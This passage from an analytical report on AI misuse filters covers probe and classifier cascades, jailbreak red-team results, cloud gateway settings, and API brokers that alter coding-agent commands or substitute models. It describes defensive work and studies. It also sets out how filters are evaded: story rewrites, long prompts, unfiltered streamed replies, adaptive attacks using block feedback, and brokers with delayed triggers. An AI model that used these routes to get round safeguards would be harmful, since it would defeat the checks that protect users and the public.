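Here ψ_t is the list of activations at that token, W is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that total into a number between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights that best separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

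The simple version has two problems. The first is that a single odd token can set off a false alarm, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the totals over 16 neighbouring tokens during training and used a running average afterwards. The second is that the training labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to classify them partway through. A dangerous reply may open with a harmless sentence, and a probe that learned to flag such sentences would block many innocent replies. The team therefore focused training on the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful.

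The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated the activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the team estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate exchange classifier. The system then combines their scores, taken before σ is applied:

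z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

For example, if the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the combined score is 0.65. Combining two detectors, called an ensemble, helps most when they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe and the classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did.

The table gives the results for all four systems. The last column shows what a company would have to see to run each one.

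| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Added computing cost (old system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% | Prompt and reply |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% | Prompt and reply |
| Cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% | Prompt and reply |
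| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% | Prompt, reply and activations |

The vulnerability counts are small. If the final system were no stronger than the old system and vulnerabilities turned up at random among the queries, it would still show one or none about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. On the same assumptions, a count that low would occur less than 5% of the time, so the improvement over the old system is probably real. But the final system's single vulnerability doesn't establish that it is harder to break than the cascade. The team also changed the tests between systems, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top prize and using the filters to guard different models.

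### Which gains an intermediary could copy

Gateways, API brokers and CDNs could run any of the first three systems. Much of the protection in Anthropic's tests came from such filters. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, 14% succeeded against a model protected only by its refusal training. Adding the prompt classifier cut that to 2%, and adding the reply classifier cut it to 0.5%.

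An intermediary would need training data, which Anthropic produced with its own unrestricted model. An intermediary without such a model could still get the data fairly easily. *AI Security Leaderboard* used a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write harmful questions and sample answers for its tests. An intermediary could also buy a ready-made filter from a cloud company, though it may be weaker than Anthropic's.

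The clearest benefit of the probe, which only the host can run, is that it reduces the computing needed for filtering. The final system added about an eighth as much computing as the cascade. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the addition at roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. There is also some evidence that the probe blocks more attacks, since the probe and classifier together let through fewer of the recorded jailbreaks than the classifier alone. But the people who wrote those jailbreaks were trying to beat other filters, and might have found different tricks against a probe.

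Nobody has yet run the same filter in two places, such as at Anthropic and at a broker, and tested both with the same attacks. The case for the host therefore relies on comparisons between different filters that one developer built for its own models. An exchange classifier would probably lose some accuracy at a broker, where it would have to handle dozens of models, but these tests can't measure how much.

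### False alarms at 100 million requests a day

Even a small error rate produces many errors on a popular service. At 100 million requests a day, a filter with a 0.38% flag rate flags 380,000 requests, and one with a 0.05% rate flags 50,000. Anthropic describes this difference as an 87% drop.

That comparison overstates the new system's improvement. The 0.38% was the rise in refusals that the 2025 chemical weapons filter caused in a small sample. On real traffic, the team's updated version of the old pair refused only 0.073% of requests, or 73,000 out of 100 million. The exchange classifier and the cascade would have refused 38,000 and 36,000, both fewer than the final system.

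It is also unclear what the 0.05% measures. Cunningham and colleagues call it a flag rate on production traffic, while Anthropic's page calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. The two may be close in practice. If one request in a million were a real attempt to build a weapon, 100 million requests would contain 100 such attempts, and at least 49,900 of the 50,000 flags would be on harmless requests.

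The rate also depends on how cautious the developer is. Anthropic measured the 0.05% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It launched the more capable Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends that choice as the alternative to delaying the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar choice for cybersecurity. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

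When that classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which makes a false alarm less disruptive. A broker could do something similar because it has other models to offer, but a CDN in front of a website could usually only return an error.

### Google and OpenAI

Cybersecurity is harder to filter than nerve agents, because network defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested filters for cybersecurity misuse at Google DeepMind, comparing probes inside Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models that read only the text of the prompt.

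Their main measure was an error score that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the text, scored 2.04%. The team's chosen probe scored 2.64% at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that used the probe for clear cases and sent about 8% of prompts to Flash did slightly better than either, though the error bars were wide.

Looking inside the model made the filter harder to fool in some tests but not others. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used published jailbreaks, while Flash, which an intermediary could also use, missed 8.7%. But when another model rewrote the attacks as innocent-sounding stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. A basic probe that the team had trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long ones, and the team had to redesign its probes to fix this.

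Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the filter.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 classifiers that use the model's activations, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). For its successor, GPT-6 Astra, the company put more effort into trained refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An intermediary could not supply that improvement because it does not train the model. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk, which requires control of the model and some knowledge of the account.

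### Tests by outsiders

Developers ran or commissioned all the tests above, and each used its own questions. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI sent the same attacks to models from four developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's researchers combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an expert. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 with the random attacks alone, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with either set of attacks.

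FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) converts these results into prices. Finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools cost about $58 for Grok and under $300 for Gemini. Finding one for the other two models, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000. The researchers saw only the final replies, so the results don't separate the effects of filters from those of trained refusals.

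The gap weakens the case for leaving filters to developers alone. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok, so the public's protection depends heavily on the least careful developer with a capable model. A broker that sells all four models could put its own filter in front of the two with weaker safeguards, which might help even if that filter were much worse than Anthropic's.

FAR.AI chose its attacks in advance. Attacks that adapt after each attempt take more resources but can beat stronger defences. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* presented an automated attack of this kind, in which the only feedback required is whether each prompt was blocked. It succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and an OpenAI input classifier. The institute says the Anthropic defence had withstood 3,700 hours of attacks by people. That description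 matches the 2025 public challenge, so the result may not apply to the final system, which includes a probe.

Any filter that blocks prompts lets an attacker learn which prompts it blocks, whoever runs it. An attacker who needs many attempts also leaves a record of blocked prompts, and the host can suspend the account unless a broker's pooled accounts hide who is responsible.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has jailbroken every system it has tested, though jailbreaks are taking longer. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models released within six months of each other. That is close to the 40-fold rise in expert effort reported in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Davies found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks,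 and credits the gains to developers' investment in safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that his team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT that spring.

Seven hours is a serious obstacle for a casual user but a minor one for a government or a criminal gang. It may become harder to find out whether the figure is still rising. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies were expected to deny the institute access to new models before release.

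## Tests and settings of filters at cloud gateways

A business that builds on someone else's model can add its own filter at a gateway, and usually buys one instead of training it. Cloudflare added a ready-made filter to its AI Gateway in February 2025 (*Introducing Guardrails in AI Gateway*, 2025). Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell similar products. How much these filters block depends heavily on settings that an app's users never see.

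### One request at Cloudflare's gateway

Suppose the business behind the chemistry-tutoring app turns on Cloudflare's filter. When the student asks about bleach and ammonia, the gateway intercepts her question and sends it to Llama Guard 3 8B, which Cloudflare runs on its own computers. Meta trained this open-weight model to recognise harmful text. It either classifies the question as safe or assigns it to a category of harm, such as "non-violent crimes".

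The business has chosen in advance what the gateway should do about each category. "Ignore" lets the prompt through. "Flag" also lets it through but logs the problem. "Block" returns an error, and because the model never receives the prompt, the business doesn't pay for a reply. The gateway checks the model's answer in the same way before passing it to the app. Liao adds that each check carries the identifier of the original request, so the business can trace a complaint to a particular verdict.

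The gateway was still using Llama Guard 3 8B in August 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*. The check typically adds about half a second to a request.

### Settings that change what gets through

Cloudflare's customers choose from a fixed list of 13 kinds of harm, plus prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read. They can set each category separately for prompts and replies. The categories are broad. Anthropic's rules distinguish mustard from mustard gas, but a Cloudflare customer has only one setting for "indiscriminate weapons". Liao wrote at the launch that customers would eventually be able to define their own categories, but the August 2026 list has no such option.

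The same list includes "defamation" and "elections", so a government that required CDNs to run this filter could extend it from weapons to political speech by changing a setting.

Filters also break down. If Llama Guard doesn't respond, Cloudflare's gateway stops the request if the business has set any category to "block", and lets it through unchecked if the business has asked only for flags. OpenAI offers app builders a free classifier that scores text for harm and leaves any blocking to the app. OpenAI's *Moderation* advises them to check for errors, because a failed check returns an error message instead of a score. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) records a partial outage of that classifier lasting about 36 hours. During such an outage, app builders have to choose between turning away honest users and running without the filter.

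Streamed replies, which the user sees as the model writes them, are harder to filter because a filter may need to read much of an answer to judge it. Cloudflare's approach depends on which of its interfaces the app uses. On one, the gateway holds the whole reply, checks it and delivers it all at once. On the other, the user receives the full stream and the gateway only logs what the filter would have flagged, so a business could set "indiscriminate weapons" to "block" and the gateway still wouldn't block any streamed replies. At TrueFoundry, another gateway company, output filters don't run on streamed replies at all.

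Other companies check replies in pieces as they stream. By default, Amazon's filter holds each piece until it has been scanned. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* also describes a faster mode that sends the text immediately and cuts the reply off if the scan finds something, though the user may already have read the harmful part. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* lets customers choose how much text, for example 50 tokens, Kong's gateway holds before sending it to Amazon's filter. But the gateway checks only prompts unless the customer changes another setting.

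A gateway usually receives the whole conversation, but its filter may check only a small part at a time. Kong's customers choose which parts to send for checking, and Cloudflare splits long texts into chunks and checks each separately. The guard models (classifiers such as Llama Guard) that *SafeDream* (2026) tested checked each turn on its own, and could detect an attack that built up over several turns only after harmful content had appeared. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that even filters that consider a whole session are quite vulnerable to such attacks.

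### Defaults and opt-outs

Microsoft applies a filter by default to the models it sells on its Foundry platform, except for audio models. Any customer can adjust the severity at which the filter acts, but only customers Microsoft has approved can turn it off. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the standard setting blocks content of medium or high severity in prompts and replies. The filter covers violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, with no separate category for weapons.

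Microsoft's settings are easy to get wrong. Its current overview calls "low" the least restrictive setting, but "low" is the strictest because it flags everything of low severity and above. An administrator who chose "high" to be safe would get the weakest filter. The filter on an AI agent also completely replaces the filter on the model behind it. If the agent's filter covers only prompts and final replies, the agent's commands to other software go unchecked.

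Amazon's customers can create a filter and attach it to their calls to a model on Bedrock, as AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains, but they don't have to. This filter is separate from the classifiers that Anthropic requires for Fable 5, which customers can't remove.

Google's Model Armor rates text on a four-step scale, while Microsoft's product uses eight steps. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of filters in Southeast Asian languages, had to convert both to a common scale before comparing them. A business that moved from one cloud to the other couldn't simply copy its settings.

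The companies' products also keep records. Cloudflare's gateway logs prompts and replies by default, though Cloudflare's *Changelog* shows that since March 2026 customers have been able to keep only details such as the model, cost and duration. A full log makes it easier to investigate a wrongly blocked request, but it also gives one more company a copy of the student's conversations.

### A broker that moderated Claude

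In 2024, the API broker OpenRouter sold some of Anthropic's Claude models in two versions. It moderated the standard version itself and left moderation of the "self-moderated" version to the provider. Its listing described the self-moderated Claude 2.0 as faster, and as identical to the standard version for any request that passed moderation. Presumably it was faster because requests didn't have to wait for OpenRouter's check. The listing doesn't show which check caught more harmful requests.

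OpenRouter's *Self-Moderated Variant*, a help page from late 2025, still described the option and suggested that models applying their own rules could make "more nuanced and context-aware" decisions.

By December 2026, OpenRouter offered filters that mainly protect the customer. A business can cap its spending, remove personal details from prompts, or reject prompts that match certain text patterns. In May 2026, OpenRouter said it had more than 30 patterns for detecting prompt injection and jailbreaks. Matching patterns adds almost no delay, but it catches only wording that someone has anticipated. The filters check requests but not replies, and only after the customer applies them.

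OpenRouter's customers can also restrict their traffic to providers that keep no data, which excludes even those that keep it only to detect abuse. This protects customers' privacy, but it leaves the provider without the stored conversations it would need to spot a pattern of misuse.

### Catch rates and false alarms

Most independent tests examine the classifier alone, without the gateway's settings. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared 15 guard models, including the one Cloudflare uses. The makers of a competing guard ran this test and had an interest in the result. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) also introduced a new filter and compared it with existing ones, while *HE-Guardrail* compared Llama Guard with two research filters. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards, including a guard model with 8 billion parameters, and didn't propose any of its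 own.

| Test | Filter | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, three sets of texts | Llama Guard 3 8B (Cloudflare's) | 38–66% | 1–8% |
| *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, three sets of texts | Llama Guard 4 12B | 16–69% | 5–24% |
| *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, three sets of texts | Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 26–42% | 0–7% |
| *GuardrailAgent* | Llama Guard 4 | – | 0.1% |
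| *GuardrailAgent* | OpenAI Moderation | – | 2.2% |
| *HE-Guardrail* | Llama Guard | – | 1.8% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Guard model, 8 billion parameters | 2% | 26%, including the model's own refusals |

Results vary widely, mostly because the tests use different texts. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard blocked 786 of 800 attack prompts, but the harmful requests in those prompts were in plain words. With the guard in place, the attacks succeeded 3% of the time. A different kind of attack succeeded 19% of the time, though the researchers made far fewer attempts.

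The 26% false alarm rate comes from 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. Without the guard, the model refused 8% of them, so the guard added about 18 percentage points. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline requests, so these figures can't be fairly compared with the 0.05% that Anthropic measured on real conversations. None of these tests measured false alarms on a gateway's ordinary traffic.

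The table gives some reason for concern about Cloudflare's choice of classifier. Llama Guard 3 rarely flagged harmless text but missed at least 38% of the harmful texts in each of the three sets. Nvidia's Nemotron guard is the same size and did better on two of them. Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger but had more false alarms on all three sets and more misses on one.

An older version, Llama Guard 2, has the opposite fault. *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guard models, found that Llama Guard 2 flagged harmless text much more often than it missed harmful text. Upgrading a filter can therefore change which requests a business blocks, even if the settings stay the same. OpenAI warns customers that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and that rules based on the model's scores may need recalibration.

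A test can also count refusals by the model behind a filter as the filter's own. To separate the two, *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) includes a comparison with no defence. The percentages in the title are the filter's own share of the refusals.

### Two filters in a row

A gateway's filter often sits in front of a developer's. Suppose the developer's filter catches 90% of attacks and the gateway's catches 80%. If their misses are independent, the gateway misses a fifth of the 10% that would get past the developer's filter, so 2% of attacks get through both. If every attack that gets past the developer's filter also gets past the gateway's, 10% get through, the same as with the developer's filter alone.

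Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two filters that check the same text:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the filters' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With miss rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the formula becomes 0.02 + 0.12ρ. This gives 2% for a correlation of zero, 5% for a modest correlation of 0.25, and 10% for a correlation of two thirds, the highest possible with these miss rates.

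False alarms accumulate more predictably. If the developer's filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests and the gateway's blocks 1% (again as an illustration), the two together block 1 − 0.9995 × 0.99, or about 1.05%, if their mistakes are independent, and 1% if their mistakes overlap completely. Adding this gateway filter would therefore cut successful attacks to a fifth at best and multiply false alarms by about 20.

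Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested how often filters miss the same actions. The tests included 560 actions that an AI agent might propose and that the filters should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these. About 1.1% would have got past both if their misses had been independent, but 5.2% did. A list of 174 text patterns missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% got past both the list and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

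This suggests that a gateway should choose a filter that works differently from the developer's, even if it is weaker on its own. Yang also added patterns for cloud computing to the list. The longer list missed fewer actions by itself, but of the actions that panels of three judges had let through, it caught none that the original list had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions by itself but still caught a few that the panels had let through.

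Yang's test favored the patterns, because the people who wrote them had used some of the same cases to improve them. Nobody in the test was trying to get around the filters, either. The original list missed 52.9% of actions from fields that the patterns weren't written for.

Buying the two filters from different companies may not make their mistakes independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on AI-written software in which combining different models made failures less correlated, but improved reliability less than half as much as fully independent failures would have. It points out that AI companies train on overlapping public data and build on some of the same models.

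Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers who adapted to the filters, though the model they protected, Vicuna-7B, was small and old. They attacked four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone. Most of the safeguards in those pairs were very weak, so this isn't strong evidence against pairing two good filters. With all seven safeguards in place, including the guard model, 2.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. That difference could easily be due to chance.

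Their stack of seven safeguards also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards changed the model's input, so the later ones checked something different from what they had checked alone. A gateway that edits prompts could interfere with a developer's filter in a similar way. OpenRouter's filters, for example, can replace suspicious text with a placeholder, although this is a smaller change than those in the experiment.

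### Open-weight models

A developer that releases a model's weights usually doesn't handle the requests people send to the model. The download includes the model's trained refusals, unless someone has removed them, but not the developer's separate filters. If a business uses the model through a cloud company, the only outside parties that can filter its requests are the cloud company and any intermediary in front of it, usually a gateway.

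Not all hosts filter every model they serve. Microsoft applies its default filter to the models in its catalogue that it serves through an API, but offers no filtering for certain types of model. Cloudflare hosts open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its filter runs in its AI Gateway, and requests to these models pass through the gateway only if the customer asks for that route.

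Some hosts may eventually process requests they can't read. *HE-Guardrail* concerns homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a model on encrypted text without decrypting it. An ordinary filter won't work when the host can't inspect the prompt or the reply, so researchers have to design filters that also run on encrypted text.

A person who runs a model at home uses neither a host company nor a gateway. They could run Llama Guard alongside the model, as a parent or a school might, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon would leave it out. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary home computer has, so many people who use them will still go through a host that could run a filter.

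## Measurements of API brokers

Cloudflare and OpenRouter publish what their filters do, and customers know which company to complain to. Much of the trade in model access is less transparent. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of well-known models, 15 of them run by people with no verifiable identity.

A broker trusted with a safety filter would have to run the software it claims to run, pass on permitted messages unchanged and keep what it reads confidential. Researchers have measured how some brokers behave in each of these respects, though they weren't studying safety filters.

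### Brokers that alter replies

A coding agent is a program that lets a model work on the user's computer. The model replies with commands, such as one to install software, and the agent runs them. A broker decrypts each reply before passing it on, so it can swap one command for another. No major developer signs its models' replies, so the agent can't verify that a command came from the model.

In *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues measured how often this happens across 28 paid brokers and 400 free ones. According to Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), the team connected an isolated coding agent to each broker, ran every command that came back and watched what the command did. The traffic also included planted credentials that nobody else had any reason to use, including keys to Amazon cloud accounts and to a cryptocurrency wallet.

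One paid and eight free brokers replaced commands with malicious ones. Someone used the planted Amazon keys sent through 17 of the free brokers, and in one case someone emptied the wallet, which held less than $50.

The true numbers may be higher, because some brokers hid what they were doing. One altered commands only after the first 50 requests. Another altered them only in projects written in Rust or Go where the user had told the agent to run commands without asking permission. Other brokers may have had triggers that the tests never set off. A regulator testing a broker's safety filter would have the same difficulty, since the broker could run the filter during the test and switch it off afterwards.

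Paying for access may not reduce the risk of key misuse much. None of the 28 paid brokers misused a planted key, but if paid brokers misused keys at the same rate as free ones, about 4%, a sample of 28 would still contain no cases about 30% of the time.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an altered reply can escape detection. The broker in the study changed one part of a bug fix to add a security weakness, then used the customer's key to have the same model reword the surrounding text to match. In 69% of cases involving real bugs in Django, a popular web framework, the broker added the weakness and the fix still passed the public tests. Detectors that looked for malicious content caught only 30% of such changes in coding tasks.

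### Which brokers the sample covers

Liu and colleagues bought their paid access on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and from shops hosted on Shopify. They found the free brokers in public online communities. According to Crosley, most of the sample came from Chinese-language sources, two open-source software packages accounted for most of the free brokers, and the study left out brokers that serve large companies or accept customers only by invitation.

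The 2% rate of tampering with replies can't be generalized to all brokers. OpenRouter and Amazon, for example, have far more to lose if a customer catches them tampering. Zhang and colleagues also excluded OpenRouter and every other service that discloses where it sends requests.

A reputable broker has the same technical power, though, and attackers can take it over. In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, widely used software for running a gateway or broker. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the code had access to every request and reply on the affected systems. A separate flaw, fixed that August, let any user of a LiteLLM proxy make the proxy send its keys for model developers' APIs to an address the user chose.

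Customers may also be using brokers they have never heard of. Crosley repeats an example from Liu and colleagues in which a Taobao seller buys from a wholesaler, which buys through OpenRouter, which forwards the request to the host. The customer chooses only the Taobao seller, but any of these companies can read and change the text. Even if OpenRouter behaves perfectly, it has no way of knowing whether the Taobao seller has altered the reply.

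Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured brokers as decoys to see how easily an unsafe broker can end up in such a chain. Other people soon began sending traffic through them, including 440 sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sessions exposed 99 credentials, and in 401 sessions the agent was already running commands without asking. The users had probably never chosen these brokers.

### Resellers that may substitute another model

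Zhang and colleagues found their 17 resellers by reading other researchers' code. They began with papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used commercial language models, 21 sent requests to an unofficial reseller. They then searched for the same web addresses elsewhere, which brought the total to 187 papers. Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints.

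Some of the models did much worse through the resellers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% with access bought from Google and about 37% through each reseller. On a legal reasoning test, its score was 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the resellers.

The team used fingerprinting to check whether the resellers were supplying the models they advertised. They sent each endpoint a fixed set of questions, turned the answers into numbers and calculated how far these were from the answers of known models. The nearest known model is the best guess at what the endpoint was running. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the nearest model was not the advertised one. At three more, it was the advertised model, but over 25% further away than the official version.

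| Advertised model | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
| GPT-5-mini | Distant match | Match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Distant match | Match | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Distant match | Gemma 2 9B |
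| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Match | DeepSeek-Chat |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. When the team tested the method on endpoints they had built themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones, a rate that would mean fewer than one false mismatch among 24. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model, detected a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons.

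Identifying the model a reseller actually used is harder. The model that resellers A and E sold as GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet it scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one would expect a much larger gap from such a substitution. The fingerprinting may have identified the wrong model, or the resellers may have sent different requests to different models. In four of the 11 mismatches, the nearest model was also larger or newer than the advertised one, a swap that a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make.

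A matching fingerprint is also weak evidence that a reseller provides the model's full performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, even on the endpoints where its medical score fell sharply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers used the real model but limited how long it could reason before answering. A reseller could also change models after a test.

The team also sent the endpoints jailbreaks and had another model score the replies for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Under an attack that reverses the letters of a request, Gemini scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. The resellers' version may have scored lower because it had less time to reason and was worse at reading backwards, not because it was safer. Under a different attack, GPT-5-mini's score was tiny both through the official endpoint (0.02) and through one reseller (0.04).

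A business that pays an API broker for GPT-5 and relies on OpenAI's filters may instead get an open-weight model with no filter.

### End users the developer can't see

Resale also makes it harder for a developer to tell who is using its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities by training their own models on its replies, a technique called distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers.

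Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 each, so many of the accounts could have looked unremarkable. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and tips from other firms. Some DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Resale therefore didn't hide these customers completely, but they sent hundreds of thousands or millions of requests. Someone who asks a broker 20 questions about a nerve agent leaves much less of a pattern.

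These are one company's accusations against its competitors, but the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have since made similar ones. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the three agencies alleged that six Chinese companies had used several routes to extract billions of tokens from American models since late 2024.

Brokers can also sell the conversations they read. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hacker News, reports that the campaigns to copy Claude included buying transcripts of users' conversations from resellers.

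The trade is fairly open. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the US government already has the tools to pursue such sellers. A law requiring brokers to run safety filters would probably work on OpenRouter, but it would have little effect on sellers who already ignore the developers' terms unless someone enforced it against them.

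### Signatures and logs

Customers can take some precautions on their own. Liu and colleagues tested a gate that blocks an agent's commands if they download from unapproved websites or install unapproved software. In Crosley's account, the gate stopped every ordinary attack in a synthetic test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. An attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time, for example by putting the malicious file on an approved website. Customers can also log their traffic, which helps them work out after an attack what a broker could have seen or changed, though it doesn't prevent the attack. Each log entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes.

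A more reliable remedy is for the developer to sign each reply with a secret key, so that the customer's software can detect any change. Email providers already sign messages in a similar way. Brokers complicate this because they often reformat replies for legitimate reasons, and even a moved space would invalidate an ordinary signature. Luo and colleagues designed a scheme, sign-c, that puts the commands into a standard form and signs only those. The customer's software also keeps a record of which routes should carry signatures, so it can detect if a broker deletes one. In tests, the scheme rejected every altered reply and no genuine ones, and increased response time by 0.0167%.

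The main obstacle to signatures is that developers have to take part, and no major developer has. Signatures also can't stop a broker from stealing passwords, because the broker reads the prompt before the developer signs anything.

Signing would still leave room for some safety filters. A broker could block a reply, though the customer would see that it was missing. If the broker rewrote a dangerous command, the customer's software would reject the result as tampering, even if the change was an improvement. Sign-c doesn't sign ordinary prose, so a broker could still remove a recipe from a chatbot's answer. Sign-c can also encrypt the body of each message, but then the broker can't read the text it is supposed to filter.

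### Brokers that can't read the traffic

AEGIS, the sealed broker that Xie and colleagues built, needs no help from developers. Its sealed component, the only part that handles readable text, is called an enclave, and the customer checks it before sending anything:

1. The broker publishes the enclave's source code and records each version in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
2. The customer reviews the code, builds it and calculates its hash, a short number that changes if any of the code does.
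3. At the start of each session, the processor signs a statement that includes the hash of the code it is actually running. The statement also identifies the encrypted connection, so the broker can't reuse one from elsewhere.
4. The customer's software sends the prompt only if the two hashes match.

This process, called attestation, proves which code is running but not that the code is harmless. Xie and colleagues therefore kept the text-handling code to 851 lines and let it send prompts only to a fixed list of addresses. Few customers would review the code themselves, but they could ask an AI coding agent to do it. In a trial with ten flaws planted in the code, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten.

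The delay grows from about six milliseconds to 183 for a four-megabyte request, such as one with large images. Customers also have to trust the maker of the processor, and researchers have broken into enclaves. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) tests a similar design by planting markers in the prompt, the reply and the broker's key. An ordinary gateway exposed all three to its operator, and the protected one exposed none.

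### A filter inside the enclave

A sealed broker could still filter messages if the filter ran inside the enclave. AEGIS has no such filter, and its security proof assumes that the enclave passes on every message unchanged. Unlike a filter that edited messages, one that only blocked them would preserve most of that guarantee, because permitted messages would still arrive exactly as sent.

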